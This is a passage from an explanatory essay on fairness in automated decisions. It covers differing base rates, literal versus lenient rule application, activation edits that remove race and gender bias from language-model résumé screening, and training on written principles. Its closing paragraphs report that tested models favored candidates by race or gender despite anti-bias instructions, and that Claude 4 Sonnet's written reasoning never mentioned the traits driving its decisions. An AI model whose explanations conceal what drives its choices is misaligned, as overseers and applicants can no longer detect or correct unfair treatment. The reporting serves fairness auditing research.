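The original panel example avoids the problem because each group has 500 qualified applicants. Where base rates differ, someone has to choose, and *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) argues that the choice depends on beliefs about how the data arose. The paper distinguishes what an institution wants to know, such as an applicant's ability, from what it can observe, such as an exam result. One belief, "what you see is what you get", is that the exam measures ability about equally well for everyone. The difference between 50 and 32 is then real, and fairness means treating people with similar results similarly, even if the groups' acceptance rates differ. The other belief, "we're all equal", is that the groups have the same ability and the exam, or something before it, created the difference. Fairness then means equal acceptance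 rates.

Each method protects people only if the matching belief is true. If a college equalizes acceptance rates when the groups differ in ability, it rejects members of one group who are more able than people it accepts from the other. If it trusts a biased exam, it passes the bias on. The college can't tell which belief is right from past decisions and exam results, because nobody observed ability itself, but outside evidence sometimes settles the question. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that some verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for Black students.

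"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral position, which no evidence about exams could refute. A college may accept that applicants differ by the time they apply, but think that nobody should lose a place for having gone to a bad school. The developer can't choose that position for the college.

### When the rule is harsher than the people who apply it

When past decisions are biased and the norm is written down, a developer could ignore the decisions and program the rule, asking people only for facts, such as whether an applicant has a gap in employment. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that asking only for facts changes the results, even when the rule depends only on those facts.

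The researchers wrote four simple codes, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a short skirt or a high sugar content. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or texts. Twenty people identified only which prohibited features each item had, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if it had any. Another twenty people read the code and judged whether the item broke it.

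Under all four codes, the feature descriptions led to more violations than the judgments of people who had read the rule. The average difference was under eight percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the people describing features about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Models trained on the descriptions also predicted violations more often where people who had read the rule saw none. Training on the descriptions reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels.

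Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who know they are judging give the benefit of the doubt, because a wrong accusation could harm someone. Rules seldom mention this leniency, so a model trained to apply a rule literally will lack it. The experiment used invented codes and online workers whose judgments had no consequences, so the difference between literal and lenient judgments may not be the same size in admissions or hiring. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether the literal or the lenient reading is correct.

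Leniency makes disavowed bias harder to correct, because prejudice can also influence how people use discretion. A recruiter might overlook a six-month gap in one applicant's file but not in another's. A program that applied the rule would treat both applicants alike by rejecting them, while a model trained to copy the recruiter would keep the favoritism. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting new judgments in conditions designed to limit bias, but acknowledge that this costs much more than using old records. If recruiters read the rule and judged files with the names removed, a model could learn their leniency with less of the favoritism.

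### Editing a language model

An employer that uses a general-purpose language model to screen résumés may have no training labels to correct. Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave models pairs of short scenarios that differed only in a person's race or gender, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction along which the model represents the trait. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation to the midpoint of that direction:

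new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If text about white candidates averages 4 along the direction and text about Black candidates averages 2, the correction sets every résumé's value to 3, the midpoint. The model can still use any information that doesn't lie along that direction.

In tests with company details or strict selection, the edit usually cut the gap in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. It also worked when the alumni network was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the direction from different texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

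The developer doesn't need to estimate past bias or measure qualification. But the edit requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers could apply it only to openly available models, and an employer renting a commercial model would depend on the vendor to make the edit. The edit also enforces equal treatment only for identical résumés. If discrimination has already given one group weaker résumés, the edited model will still rate those résumés lower.

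### Training on written principles

Developers can also write the norm down and train a language model to follow it. In Constitutional AI, an influential version that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticized and revised its own answers according to a short list of principles, and the developers trained it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of which answer was less harmful. This reduces the influence of raters' reactions, but the comparing model has biases too. For example, language models penalize African American English more when they compare texts side by side than when they rate each text separately.

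In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a much longer document that describes the values and behavior it intends for its Claude models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving away from training on a simple list. Anthropic uses the document to generate training data and rank answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). A University of Oxford commentary (2026) counts equal treatment among the constitution's ethical standards. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (thezvi) notes that an earlier version included the heading "Uphold fairness".

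Such phrases don't specify which kind of equality the model should follow or how much equal treatment should count against a user's other instructions. A developer could make equal treatment a fixed requirement, as Kazeev and Phan propose for honesty and lawfulness, so that the model can't give it up to produce a more useful answer.

Whether stated principles change behavior depends on the setting. In the résumé audits, instructions against bias worked with a simple prompt but failed with a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks tested four of these instructions, ranging from a reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. When the prompt included Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black candidates by 6% to 9% despite the instructions. Asking the models to reason before answering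 removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

This is overcorrection if the norm is equal treatment, and more recent audits suggest it isn't confined to a few prompts. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favored Black names. But the penalty on African American English persists, so a model can overcorrect for one signal of race and undercorrect for another. Because these audits tested finished models, they can't show how much any written principle contributed. A direct test would train the same model with and without the principle and give both versions realistic files.

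Diversity language on companies' careers pages does not seem to be the main cause of the overcorrection, because the gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted every such phrase from Meta's description. A developer could not be sure what a stronger instruction would do, because the gap varied with the wording and reached 15 percentage points for some combinations of model, company and instruction.

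In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10% to 11% more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or gender. Its written reasoning about those résumés never mentioned race or gender, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the bias.
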